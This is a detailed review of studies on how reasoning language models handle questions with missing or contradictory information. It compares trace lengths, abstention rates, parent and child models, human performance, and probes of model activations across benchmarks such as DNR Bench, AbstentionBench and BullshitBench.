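The DNR ("Don't Reason") test has 150 prompts that people find easy, 50 of them plainly unanswerable. The rest include references to documents that don't exist, arithmetic with a contradiction in it, and long technical preambles that end in "how have you been?" Hashemi and colleagues report that reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary. Tsvilodub and colleagues made a quite different comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, and found that traces were only slightly longer on unanswerable questions.

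| Test | Compared with | Instructions in the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, school problems | Same model, intact question | None | 1.7 to 4.4 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | GPT-4o, same prompt | None | Up to 70 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | GPT-4o, same prompt | Say so if there is no answer | 2 to 20 |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, four small models | Same model, answerable questions | Information may be missing; if so, stop at once | About 1.2 |

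The choice of baseline accounts for much of the gap. In *DNR Bench*, the "necessary" length is whatever GPT-4o wrote, so the ratio includes the ordinary wordiness of reasoning models as well as the effect of the fault. The school problems show how much this matters. If we compare R1 on the damaged questions with GPT-4o on the same questions, we get

3,246 / 202 = (3,246 / 1,226) × (1,226 / 212) × (212 / 202) ≈ 2.6 × 5.8 × 1.05 ≈ 16.

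Only the 2.6 measures R1's reaction to the missing number. The 5.8 is the ratio of R1's length to GPT-4o's on sound questions, and the 1.05 reflects GPT-4o's slightly shorter replies to damaged ones. The same results can therefore give a ratio of 2.6 or 16. Replies can also be shorter than GPT-4o's. It used about 300 tokens on the curtain question, but when the researchers' colleagues answered a sample of the prompts, about 80% of their answers were 20 words or fewer.

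The way the team chose its prompts also pushed the ratio up. In the version published a year later, Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) explain that they tested their first, handwritten prompts on several models and looked for failures, partly by comparing token counts with those of a non-reasoning model. GPT-4o then wrote more prompts along the same lines. The team therefore selected for almost the same quantity it later reported. This is a reasonable way to find out how badly a model can behave, but the 70 shouldn't be read as the typical effect of an unanswerable question.

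Ma and colleagues report a similarly extreme case from a milder edit. In the original problem about Zaid's salary, he donates a quarter of what remains after rent, and the solution takes a few lines of arithmetic. The altered version changes the quarter to three quarters. In the response they print, a reasoning model alternated between apologies and new attempts, and they left out 14,188 tokens of it. They describe such responses as failing to converge. Across the whole test, reasoning models used phrases such as "rethink" and "I misunderstood" much more often on flawed problems, but general-purpose models and those specialised in mathematics did not.

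Prompt wording also affects trace length. *DNR Bench* gives the best evidence for this because it tested the same models on the same questions with and without instructions. When the models were told to say if a prompt was unanswerable, incorrect or contained no question, the ratio to GPT-4o fell to between 2 and 20. One arithmetic prompt divides 200 mL of milk in a way that can't add up. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 identified the contradiction quickly but wrote over 29,000 tokens about it. With instructions to avoid such traps, it replied correctly within 2,760 tokens.

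Even with instructions, R1's responses were still longer than those of a non-reasoning model. Within a 1,000-token limit and without instructions, R1 recognised none of the 50 unanswerable prompts, while GPT-4o recognised 42%. With instructions, the figures rose to 20% for R1 and 98% for GPT-4o.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a stronger prompt, which also told the model to stop at once. Given their data and statistical model, the posterior probability that traces are longer on average for unanswerable questions is 85%. That is below the 95% that researchers usually want, and it covers only whether the traces are longer, not by how much.

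Their analysis may make the effect look more doubtful than it is. It explains average lengths by question type alone, so the large differences between models count as noise. A similar analysis of non-reasoning models gave a plausible range from 759 tokens shorter to 714 longer, which is far too wide to detect a change of 200. The ranges are much narrower for four small reasoning models that they later retrained, which averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions (1,210 to 1,312) and 1,055 on answerable ones (1,010 to 1,100). For these four, the lengthening looks real but small, at about 20%.

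The prompt is probably not the only reason that this figure is so much lower than those of Fan and colleagues. Half the questions came from AbstentionBench, where the faults are more varied and the answerable questions are not otherwise identical to the faulty ones. A limit of 10,000 tokens cut off the longest responses. Most of the models were also newer, and their developers may have trained them to be less wordy. Because all of this changed at once, it is unclear from these results how much each change contributed. A next step would be to run the newer models on the original pairs with no warning.

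Some of the lengthening may also have little to do with missing information. In *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, reasoning models generally used more tokens in the responses they got wrong than in those they got right. This held for large and small models from different developers. One model, Mirothinker 1.5 30B, reached its limit of 32,000 tokens in 13% of its responses.

This matters for matched pairs because R1 solved about 95% of the intact school problems, whereas the damaged ones have no correct number. The length ratio therefore mostly compares success with failure. The medical questions that the model got wrong were probably harder, so that result doesn't show that failing makes a model write more. Comparing damaged questions with intact ones that the same model gets wrong would still be a useful check. R1 failed on only about 30 of the intact school problems, so the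 comparison would need a harder set of problems.

### The cost in tokens and waiting time

Reasoning models produce text one token at a time, so longer traces mean longer waits. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, R1 would take about 25 seconds on an average intact school problem and 65 seconds on a damaged one. The distilled Qwen model would take over four minutes on an average formula, and the response about the milk would take nearly ten minutes. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the extra text on a damaged school problem would cost about 2 cents for R1, and the milk response would cost 29 cents.

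The effect on a whole service depends on how often faulty questions arrive. If 5% of the school problems sent to R1 lacked a number, average output would rise from 1,226 tokens to 1,327, or 8%, which most operators could tolerate. Runaway traces are a bigger problem. If a model normally used 519 tokens, as the distilled Qwen model does on intact problems, but used 12,911 on 5% of questions, average output would more than double. Researchers reported in 2026 that faulty questions can inflate output by up to 26.1 times, so a flood of them could tie up computers that other users need.

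## Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models and with people

A model that writes longer traces isn't necessarily better at recognising that a question has no answer. On the school problems with a number deleted, R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o but abstained on 16.5% of them, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. This doesn't establish that reasoning training caused the difference, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, data and much else. Non-reasoning models also vary widely. On the bare formulas, Fan and colleagues measured abstention rates from 20% for Gemini 1.5 to 85.7% for Gemma 2 27B, both Google models.

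A fairer comparison is between a reasoning model and the instruct model it was built from. The two models have the same architecture, size and pretraining data, so any difference between them must come from later training or from how the researchers ran the test.

### Reasoning models and their parents

Kirichenko and colleagues used the 20 datasets of AbstentionBench to compare two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were trained from. They compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct distilled from R1 with the original, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their table also includes o1 and GPT-4o, but o1 is not known to have been trained from GPT-4o.

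| Model | Type | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Parent | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | Child | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Parent | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | Child | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | Instruct | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 80% | 66% |

The paper's table shows that abstention fell by 20 percentage points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. The paper gives the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points. The reasoning models abstained 30% and 39% less often, respectively, than the models they were trained from. The true drop may be larger. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, the real average drop would be 24 / (0.83 − 0.09), or about 32 points.

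Both trained models answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the models they were trained from, so the training had not simply damaged them. But they abstained less often than OLMo 7B, a small instruct model with 56% accuracy that abstained on 54% of the unanswerable questions. When someone typed the meaningless phrase "doable computer circle forest", though, OLMo explained that this was a virtual forest for controlling computer programs.

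Part of the drop could come from the words "Final Answer" that Kirichenko and colleagues inserted after the traces. But Fan and colleagues also tested the second pair, using different questions, a different judge and no added instructions. Abstention fell from 44% for Qwen to 16% for s1.1 on the school problems, and from 98.3% to 57% on the mismatched questions. A drop that large on such obvious faults is hard to attribute to one test's procedure.

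These pairs measure the combined effect of everything that changed in the later training. Both reasoning models were trained on long responses written by another model, and if few of those responses ended in abstention, the reasoning models may abstain less for that reason alone. Training the same starting models on short answers to the same problems would test this, but neither study did so. Because both reasoning models were distilled, the pairs also provide little direct evidence about outcome-based training.

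*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* extends the comparison to six newer or smaller pairs, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some of these are siblings, trained from a common starting point, rather than parent and child. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared how well each model answered sound questions with how well it abstained on the others. If the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), their result is

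(odds of a correct answer / odds of abstaining) for reasoning models ÷ the same ratio for instruct models = e^1.67 ≈ 5.3.

The reasoning models therefore leaned much further towards answering. But a high figure can reflect better answers as well as fewer abstentions. If reasoning training raised accuracy from 60% to 89% and left abstention unchanged, the figure would be about 5.4. The accuracy gains in AbstentionBench were too small to have this effect. The same calculation for Qwen and s1.1 gives about 4.3, with a factor of 1.33 from better answers and 3.25 from fewer abstentions.

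### Giving the same model more tokens

A reasoning model differs from the model it was trained from in both its training and the length of its traces. To separate the two effects, Kirichenko and colleagues used a single model, s1.1, and made it stop reasoning and answer after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

As its reasoning budget grew, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly. It did not get better at abstaining on the school problems stripped of their context, and it abstained less often on the unanswerable word problems that Sun and colleagues wrote. The trend was similar whether s1.1 always chose the most likely next token or sampled with some randomness.

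The results for the distilled Llama were less complete. On both sets of word problems, its traces usually ended well before the limit, often below 512 tokens, so raising the limit changed little. On the university-level mathematics and science questions, raising the limit generally increased accuracy and reduced abstention, as it did with s1.1. Unless the researchers added a phrase to trigger the final answer, the model often kept reasoning past the cutoff.

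A model stopped at 512 tokens may abstain because it hasn't finished its calculation. On an unanswerable question, that would count as a success even though the model hadn't detected the problem. Ruling this out would require the false abstention rate at each budget, but the published curves show only accuracy and the abstention rate. The largest budget, 4,096 tokens, is also too small to cover runaway traces of 10,000 tokens or more. The experiment shows that extra reasoning within an ordinary range doesn't help a model abstain, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the model to guess.

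OpenAI lets users set o1's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but doesn't say exactly what the setting changes. The setting had mixed effects on abstention.

| o1's reasoning effort | Science questions | School problems | University and high-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

On science questions, abstention rose and then fell. On the other two sets, it fell only slightly. If reasoning steadily harmed abstention, the science questions should have shown a clearer decline, since abstention there had plenty of room to fall.

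### Reasoning models that keep up

In the tests of Fan and colleagues, o1 was again an exception. These are the abstention rates for most of the models they tested.

| Model | Type | Bare formulas | Mismatched questions | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Instruct | 20.0% | 99.0% | 54.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Instruct | 85.7% | 92.0% | 53.8% | 38.5% |
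| Phi-3-medium | Instruct | 48.0% | 98.7% | 47.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | Instruct | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 66.0% | 96.7% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | Reasoning | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
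| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| s1.1 | Reasoning | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |

On the school problems, o1 had the highest rate of all. With 582 questions, its lead over GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but its lead over Gemini 1.5 could be. A model can evidently learn to write long traces without ending up worse at abstaining than a typical instruct model. This training may still have made o1 worse at abstaining than the model it was trained from, but OpenAI has not published a model that would allow the comparison.

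The instruct models also did poorly in the table. Even Gemini 1.5, the best of the five, failed to abstain on nearly half of the problems. Fan and colleagues describe the instruct models as much better at handling missing premises, and on the school problems they mostly were.

Whether a model abstains depends heavily on how obvious it is that information is missing. At its default effort, o1 abstained on 95% of the school problems in AbstentionBench, where everything before the question had been removed, but on only 55.7% when a single number was missing. The two tests also used different judges, but the 39-point difference is probably due to the questions. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 91% of the AbstentionBench version, so a high score there is weak evidence of how a model would handle a single missing number.

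Nearly all the models did badly on the competition problems. Qwen and s1.1 each abstained on 8 of the 52 problems that Fan and colleagues appear to have scored. Reasoning training may have done no harm on these problems because Qwen already missed most of the gaps without it. Gemma abstained on the most, 20, but it also abstained on 6 of the intact problems, so some of its apparent success may be general caution. o1 abstained on 16 and GPT-4o on 8, but that difference might be due to chance.

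Finding a gap in a hard problem takes mathematical skill, which should favour reasoning models. Ma and colleagues found that these models were better at spotting unreasonable problems, although their replies often failed to converge.

These results may differ so much from those of Fan and colleagues because the problems have different kinds of fault. Most of Ma and colleagues' problems contain a false assumption or conflicting conditions, which careful calculation tends to expose. Someone who works out Zaid's spending, for example, will get −$200 and see that something is wrong. A missing number produces no such contradiction, since the model can invent a value and complete the calculation. If this is right, extra reasoning should help with contradictions but do little for missing premises, and a test that mixes the two could show either result.

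### How people handle the same questions

Fan and colleagues say that people are often immune to missing-premise questions and quickly challenge them, but they did not test anyone. Tsvilodub and colleagues did test people, recruiting 126 online and analysing the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions, three of them unanswerable, from a pool of 24. Half of the pool was school mathematics questions from QuestBench and the rest were common-sense questions from AbstentionBench.

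The participants first pressed a button to say whether the question was "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". They then typed the answer or explained what was missing. Some questions were worth more points than others, and points above a threshold earned a small bonus.

People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the difference at about 3%, with a plausible range from 13% in one direction to 21% in the other (β = 0.03, range −0.14 to 0.19, where β is the difference in the natural logarithm of the time).

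That range easily excludes the doubling or quadrupling that Fan and colleagues found in reasoning models, but not a small effect. The four small reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues later retrained wrote only about 20% more on unanswerable questions, so the contrast between people and those models is less certain than the paper suggests.

Total time includes typing, and explaining what is missing may take longer than typing a number. The researchers therefore also analysed the time before the button press and again found no clear difference between the two kinds of question.

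On the mathematics questions, people took about 39% longer (e^0.33) on hard answerable problems than on unanswerable ones, with a plausible range of 15% to 68%. Difficulty made no difference to the time they spent on unanswerable problems. This is consistent with people stopping when they find the gap, without carrying out the remaining steps, although response times alone can't show what they were thinking.

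People also answered some unanswerable questions, often because they had made a specific assumption or settled an ambiguity in their own way. They recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, but in mathematics they were better at recognising answerable ones.

The participants still did better than every reasoning model in the comparison. Their odds of getting an unanswerable question right were about 2.8 times those of the models (e^1.03). The models were told in their prompt that information might be missing, and the participants saw examples of unanswerable questions before they began, so the results don't show how either group handles a faulty question without warning.

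In other ways the comparison favours people. The researchers chose the 24 human questions partly for sounding natural, while the models faced 500 from each benchmark. They also dropped a third of the participants for inattention, which left a more careful group, though low pay (£1.20 for about 17 minutes) may have reduced their effort. More importantly, people had two buttons for saying whether the question had an answer. The models had to write a free reply, and a model that identified the gap but still guessed counted as wrong. A closer comparison would give the models the same two buttons, or give people a blank box and no hint.

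### Later models

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2024 or early 2025. In May 2026, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* reported that a group of open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with insufficient information, though they did very well on solvable ones. The lowest rate came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, which answered 91.8% of the solvable questions correctly. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from July 2025, answered 97.5% of them correctly but abstained only slightly more often than the distilled model, at 21.1%.

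Small models of a similar age did much better in tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues. Before any retraining, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning models abstained on 46% of AbstentionBench's subjective and false-premise questions and on 69% of the rest. The most likely reason is the prompt, which told the models to abstain if information was missing. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's rate rose from 21.1% to 65.8% when it was told to check for missing information first.

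For models from early 2026, the widest comparison is BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsense questions by Peter Gostev. The questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in meaningless ways. One legal question, for example, concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution. These questions are closer to ones with a false premise than to ones with a missing number, and no extra detail from the user would fix them.

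Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, classified each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. The scores below are the rates of clear pushback.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
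| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Among other developers' models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model, scored 13%. Google's newest model in the test did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 48%. General ability therefore doesn't seem to guarantee this skill. Arena suggests that particular training choices explain Anthropic's lead. This is plausible but untested, since nobody outside the company can compare its models with and without those choices.

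More reasoning had no consistent effect. *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' critique of the test, used a slightly earlier set of results to compare 25 models at different reasoning settings. Reasoning helped 8 of them, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. On a scale from 0 to 2, it raised the scores of Anthropic's models by 0.04 on average and lowered those of OpenAI's by 0.09. Scores fell most for models from the Chinese company Moonshot, by an average of 0.27.

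The critique argues that much of this harm comes from how replies are marked. A reply scores 0 if it treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, or if the answer is more prominent than the objection. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it 0. AbstentionBench's more lenient rule might have counted that caveat as abstention, so rates from the two tests are not comparable.

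Ashita Orbis also found that reasoning made Claude models' replies shorter and other models' replies longer, and that longer replies tended to lose marks. The link was weak. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation. The other developers' replies grew by an average of 155 characters from a typical length of nearly 4,000, and an increase of about 4% is unlikely to hide many objections.

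One of the critique's examples suggests that the content changed too. On another legal question, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning began by saying the effect in question was zero. With reasoning, it began "This is a magnificent question" and built an answer from several theories. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second reply, but a lawyer who relied on it would still believe the nonsense, so a score of 0 seems fair.

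The marking also makes little difference to the gap between developers. About 6% of the replies marked as accepting nonsense contained an explicit sign that the model had noticed it. Giving those replies half marks would raise OpenAI's average from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. Bias from the Claude judge doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either, because it gave Anthropic's models slightly lower marks than the other two judges did. Only the OpenAI judge favoured its own company's models.

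A more serious problem is that every question in the test is nonsense. A model that objected to everything would score 100%, and the results don't measure how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reject an unusual question that makes sense. The questions are also public, so developers could train later models on them, deliberately or not.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, and a high score on nonsense questions would not show how those models handle a missing number. The 4-billion-parameter models did much worse on subjective and false-premise questions than on other faults, so skill with one kind of fault is a poor guide to skill with another. It would be more direct to test the newer models on pairs of questions that differ only in one deleted number, at several reasoning settings and with no warning in the prompt.

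## Finding where in the trace the fault is noticed

A model that confidently answers a question with a missing number may have overlooked the gap, or it may have noted in its trace that the number was missing and then carried on. The final answer can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to study the trace, or the model's internal activity, to tell them apart. The difference matters because a model that overlooks gaps has to get better at checking questions, while one that spots them and carries on has to learn when to stop.

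If a model overlooks that a question is missing information, its trace should read much like one for a sound question, except that it uses an invented number as though the problem had supplied it. If someone interrupts the trace and asks for an answer, the model should give a number, and it should struggle to explain what is wrong with the question.

If the model notices the gap but keeps reasoning, a remark about missing information should appear early, with most of the trace after it. Interrupting the model should often produce "I don't know" and the right reason. A model can also miss some gaps and notice others but continue anyway.

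### Judging the trace one step at a time

Fan and colleagues showed GPT-4o each trace one step, or paragraph, at a time. They asked it whether the paragraph expressed doubt that the answer depended on some unspecified condition, and recorded the first paragraph that did. GPT-4o's verdicts were not very stable, so the researchers did this three times. These are the results for the school problems with one number deleted.

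| Model | Traces containing doubt | Average step of first doubt | Average steps in response | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 | 16.5% |
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 | 24.6% |
| s1.1 | 100% | 1.6 | 80 | 16.0% |

Doubt appeared in 99.6% of QwQ-32B's traces, on average at step 1.8 of 98. On the bare formulas, it appeared in every trace from all four models.

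R1's trace about the price of Kyle's book, which ended with an assumed discount, fits this pattern. The trace's first two paragraphs both mention the missing discount.

The high percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the judge had many chances to find doubt in each trace. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly reported doubt in 5% of ordinary paragraphs. In a trace of 54 paragraphs, it would then find at least one with probability

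1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 94%.

But the first false alarm would come at about step 16 on average, not step 2. So how early the doubt appears is better evidence than how often it appears.

The main omission is that Fan and colleagues don't report suspicion rates for the intact problems. Reasoning models often begin by restating the question and considering what it means, and a judge might count some of that as doubt. s1.1 wrote "wait" an average of six times per response to intact problems. If R1 expressed doubt about 95% of damaged problems and 10% of intact ones, its doubts would be a good guide to which problems are damaged. If it expressed doubt about 70% of intact problems, its doubts would be nearly useless, and R1 would be right to ignore most of them.

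Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in traces as abstention lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Doubt appears in 100% of s1.1's traces, so its doubts are the least useful of any model's for telling whether a question has an answer.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* uses a similar method but goes sentence by sentence. Tsvilodub and colleagues had a Qwen3 instruct model label whether each sentence stated that information was missing. General hedging and plans to check for missing information did not count. On unanswerable questions, the tested models reached the first such statement within about the first 25% of the trace.

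The warning in the prompt encourages models to look for a gap, so this result is harder to interpret as a measure of what they notice unaided. Their failure to stop is more striking, though, because the same prompt included an instruction to stop at once.

Judge errors could also produce an early first mention. The researchers checked the judge against more than 700 sentences that one of them had labelled, all from a single model's traces. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence, was 0.87. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, its first false alarm would come at about the eighth sentence. At an assumed 20 tokens per sentence, that is about an eighth of the way through a trace of 1,261 tokens, the average for the four models the researchers later retrained. The judge's actual false alarm rate may be much lower, but readers would need to know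 it to interpret the 25% figure with confidence.

### Invented answers and unfinished traces

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, intervened in the traces as well as reading them. They tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SUM, the set of altered competition problems, and on a sample of Sun and colleagues' word problems. For the mathematics problems, they prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information.

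They sorted the failures into two types. A "hallucinated answer" is a finished response that relies on invented details. "Cognitive fixation" means the model had not closed its trace after 10,000 tokens. The table lists these as invented answers and unfinished traces.

| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: invented | SUM: unfinished | Word problems: abstained | Word problems: invented | Word problems: unfinished |
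|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 30.7% | 53.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-7B distilled from R1 | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen-14B distilled from R1 | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 80.0% | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 82.3% | 17.3% | 0.3% |

On the competition problems, every model had more unfinished traces than traces ending in an invented answer. On the word problems, the reverse was true. A likely reason is that a model can do the arithmetic in a word problem once it invents one plausible number, while a competition problem may have no obvious value to invent.

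Some unfinished traces may be slow attempts at hard mathematics, since these models averaged roughly 2,700 to 4,200 tokens even on answerable competition problems. The paper's length figures don't match its table. If 55.3% of the distilled Llama's traces had reached 10,000 tokens, its average would be at least 5,530, but the paper gives 5,088. Either some of the "unfinished" traces ended sooner, or the two figures come from different runs.

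One of the printed examples asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗. In the unfinished trace, the model identifies the fault when it writes that the problem may lack sufficient information, but it then turns to whether the operation is associative and keeps returning to the same sentence in the question.

The other problem concerns an appliance sold through a television advertisement. The trace opens by adding three payments of $29.98 and a shipping charge of $9.99, and the final answer is 6. The problem never mentions a $9.99 charge, but the printed part of the trace treats it as given. The originals of the SUM problems are publicly available, so the model may have partly memorized this one. In that case, it may never have detected that the charge was missing.

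### Interrupting the trace

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces to see how the models would answer partway through. They stopped unfinished traces at each "wait" and traces with invented answers at each paragraph break. At each stop, they added the words "Final Answer" to make the model answer. They also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable.

More than half of the unfinished traces produced "I don't know" at some stopping point. A notable share of the traces with invented answers did too, and that share grew with model size. Both types of failed trace also produced a high proportion of correct explanations.

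These results suggest that the models could often have abstained, but they are weaker evidence that the models had already found the fault. The request for an explanation reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a model that had noticed nothing could then search for a flaw. A better control would be to make the same request about the intact twin of each question and count how often the models invented a flaw.

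Asking for a final answer is fairer, because the words "Final Answer" seem, if anything, to encourage a definite reply. However, the original prompt already allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and stopping a long trace dozens of times gives the model many chances to say it, so a single "I don't know" may mean little.

Liu and colleagues also tried urging the model to abstain whenever its interrupted answer was "I don't know". On answerable competition problems, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, so the models must have given this reply partway through some problems they would otherwise have solved. The drop understates how often this happened, because a model could ignore the urging and solve the problem anyway. Still, accuracy should have fallen further if interrupted answers were no better than chance at separating answerable from unanswerable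 questions.

Liu and colleagues also measured how confident the models were when they gave this reply. If the n tokens of the reply had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of about 0.80. In both types of failure, average confidence in "I don't know" was lower than in traces that ended in abstention, and the models gave that reply at fewer of the stopping points.

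According to Liu and colleagues, the models recognise that the question is unanswerable but lack the confidence to act on it. The same numbers also fit the simpler explanation that the models were less sure anything was wrong. If so, "to err knowingly" is too strong for many of these cases, because half suspecting a fault isn't the same as recognising it, and the difference between overlooking a fault and ignoring it is partly one of degree.

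### Probing the model's activations

A model can also carry information that never appears in its text. As it processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. For an activation vector x, Liu and colleagues' probe computes

p = σ(θ · x),

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They interpreted p as the probability that the question was unanswerable.

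They trained one probe per layer on 2,000 matched pairs from SUM, sampling 1,000 activations from each trace, and used another 200 pairs to choose the best layer. To classify a new question, they averaged the probe's predictions over the tokens up to a given point. Accuracy rose steadily as the trace went on, and for most models it passed 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another measure is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unanswerable question than to a randomly chosen answerable one. On SUM, this chance was between 0.88 and 0.94. It was 0.91 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, although that model abstained on only 21.1% of the unanswerable problems.

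OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the SUM alterations, so the probes might have learned to recognise its wording rather than missing information. But they worked about as well or better on the word problems by Sun and colleagues, which they had not seen in training, with scores of 0.87 to 0.97, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The rise in accuracy over the trace is harder to interpret. Averaging over more tokens reduces noise, so accuracy would improve even if the underlying signal stayed the same. The activations also reflect the text the model has already written. Once a trace contains "the problem lacks sufficient information", the probe may just be detecting that sentence. The probes and the step-by-step judges may therefore be measuring much the same thing.

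The published accuracies also combine questions on which a model abstained with those on which it failed to abstain, and only the failures matter here. Suppose a probe flags 80% of unanswerable questions, including all those on which the model abstained. For the distilled Llama, which abstained on 17%, the probe would flag 63 of every 83 failures, or 76%. For Qwen3-14B, which abstained on 54%, it would flag 26 of every 46, or 57%. The evidence for unused information is therefore strongest for the models that abstain least.

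Even for those models, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose its next words. To test that, researchers would need to change the activations in the direction the probe detects and check whether the model becomes more likely to abstain. Liu and colleagues instead used the probe to decide when to insert a written instruction. This raised abstention but doesn't show whether the model uses the information without the instruction. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the same method on another small model, it abstained wrongly at a rate of 33%, so the probe's signal may be less reliable on other questions.

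### The detection-to-abstention gap

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measures both kinds of failure on the same scale. Let D be the share of unanswerable questions on which the model recognises in its trace that information is missing, and A the share on which it abstains in its final reply. The detection-to-abstention gap is D − A. If every abstention follows a detection, the model acts on a share A / D of the faults it detects. Five people checked this condition on 200 abstaining responses and found that the model had identified the missing information in all of them.

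Gu and colleagues measured the gap between detecting faults and abstaining before and after a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention on unanswerable questions and correct answers on the rest. After this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected 77.8% of the faults and abstained on 63.6% of the questions, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. It abstained on 82% of the questions whose faults it detected.

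However, the paper gives two different detection rates for this model. Its results tables list 69.4% instead of 77.8%, with the same abstention rate. The lower figure shrinks the gap between detection and abstention to 5.8 points and raises the share of detected cases in which the model abstains to 92%. The table below uses both detection rates and divides each set of unanswerable questions into three groups, calculated from the published rates.

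| Model | Abstained | Detected the fault but did not abstain | Did not detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B distilled from R1, before training | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen-14B distilled from R1, after training | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3, before training | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3, after training (D = 77.8%) | 63.6% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, after training (D = 69.4%) | 63.6% | 5.8% | 30.6% |

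Before training, both models acted on only about 40% of the faults they detected. But in every row, most failures were failures to detect the fault. These made up 60% of Qwen3's failures before training and 67% of the distilled model's.

This result is very different from that of Fan and colleagues, who found doubt in at least 83% of traces. One reason is that the judges looked for different things, and passing doubt is much more common than a clear diagnosis. Fan and colleagues required only a single paragraph that expressed doubt about an unspecified condition, while Gu and colleagues' judge saw the question and the response together and had to decide whether the model had detected the missing conditions.

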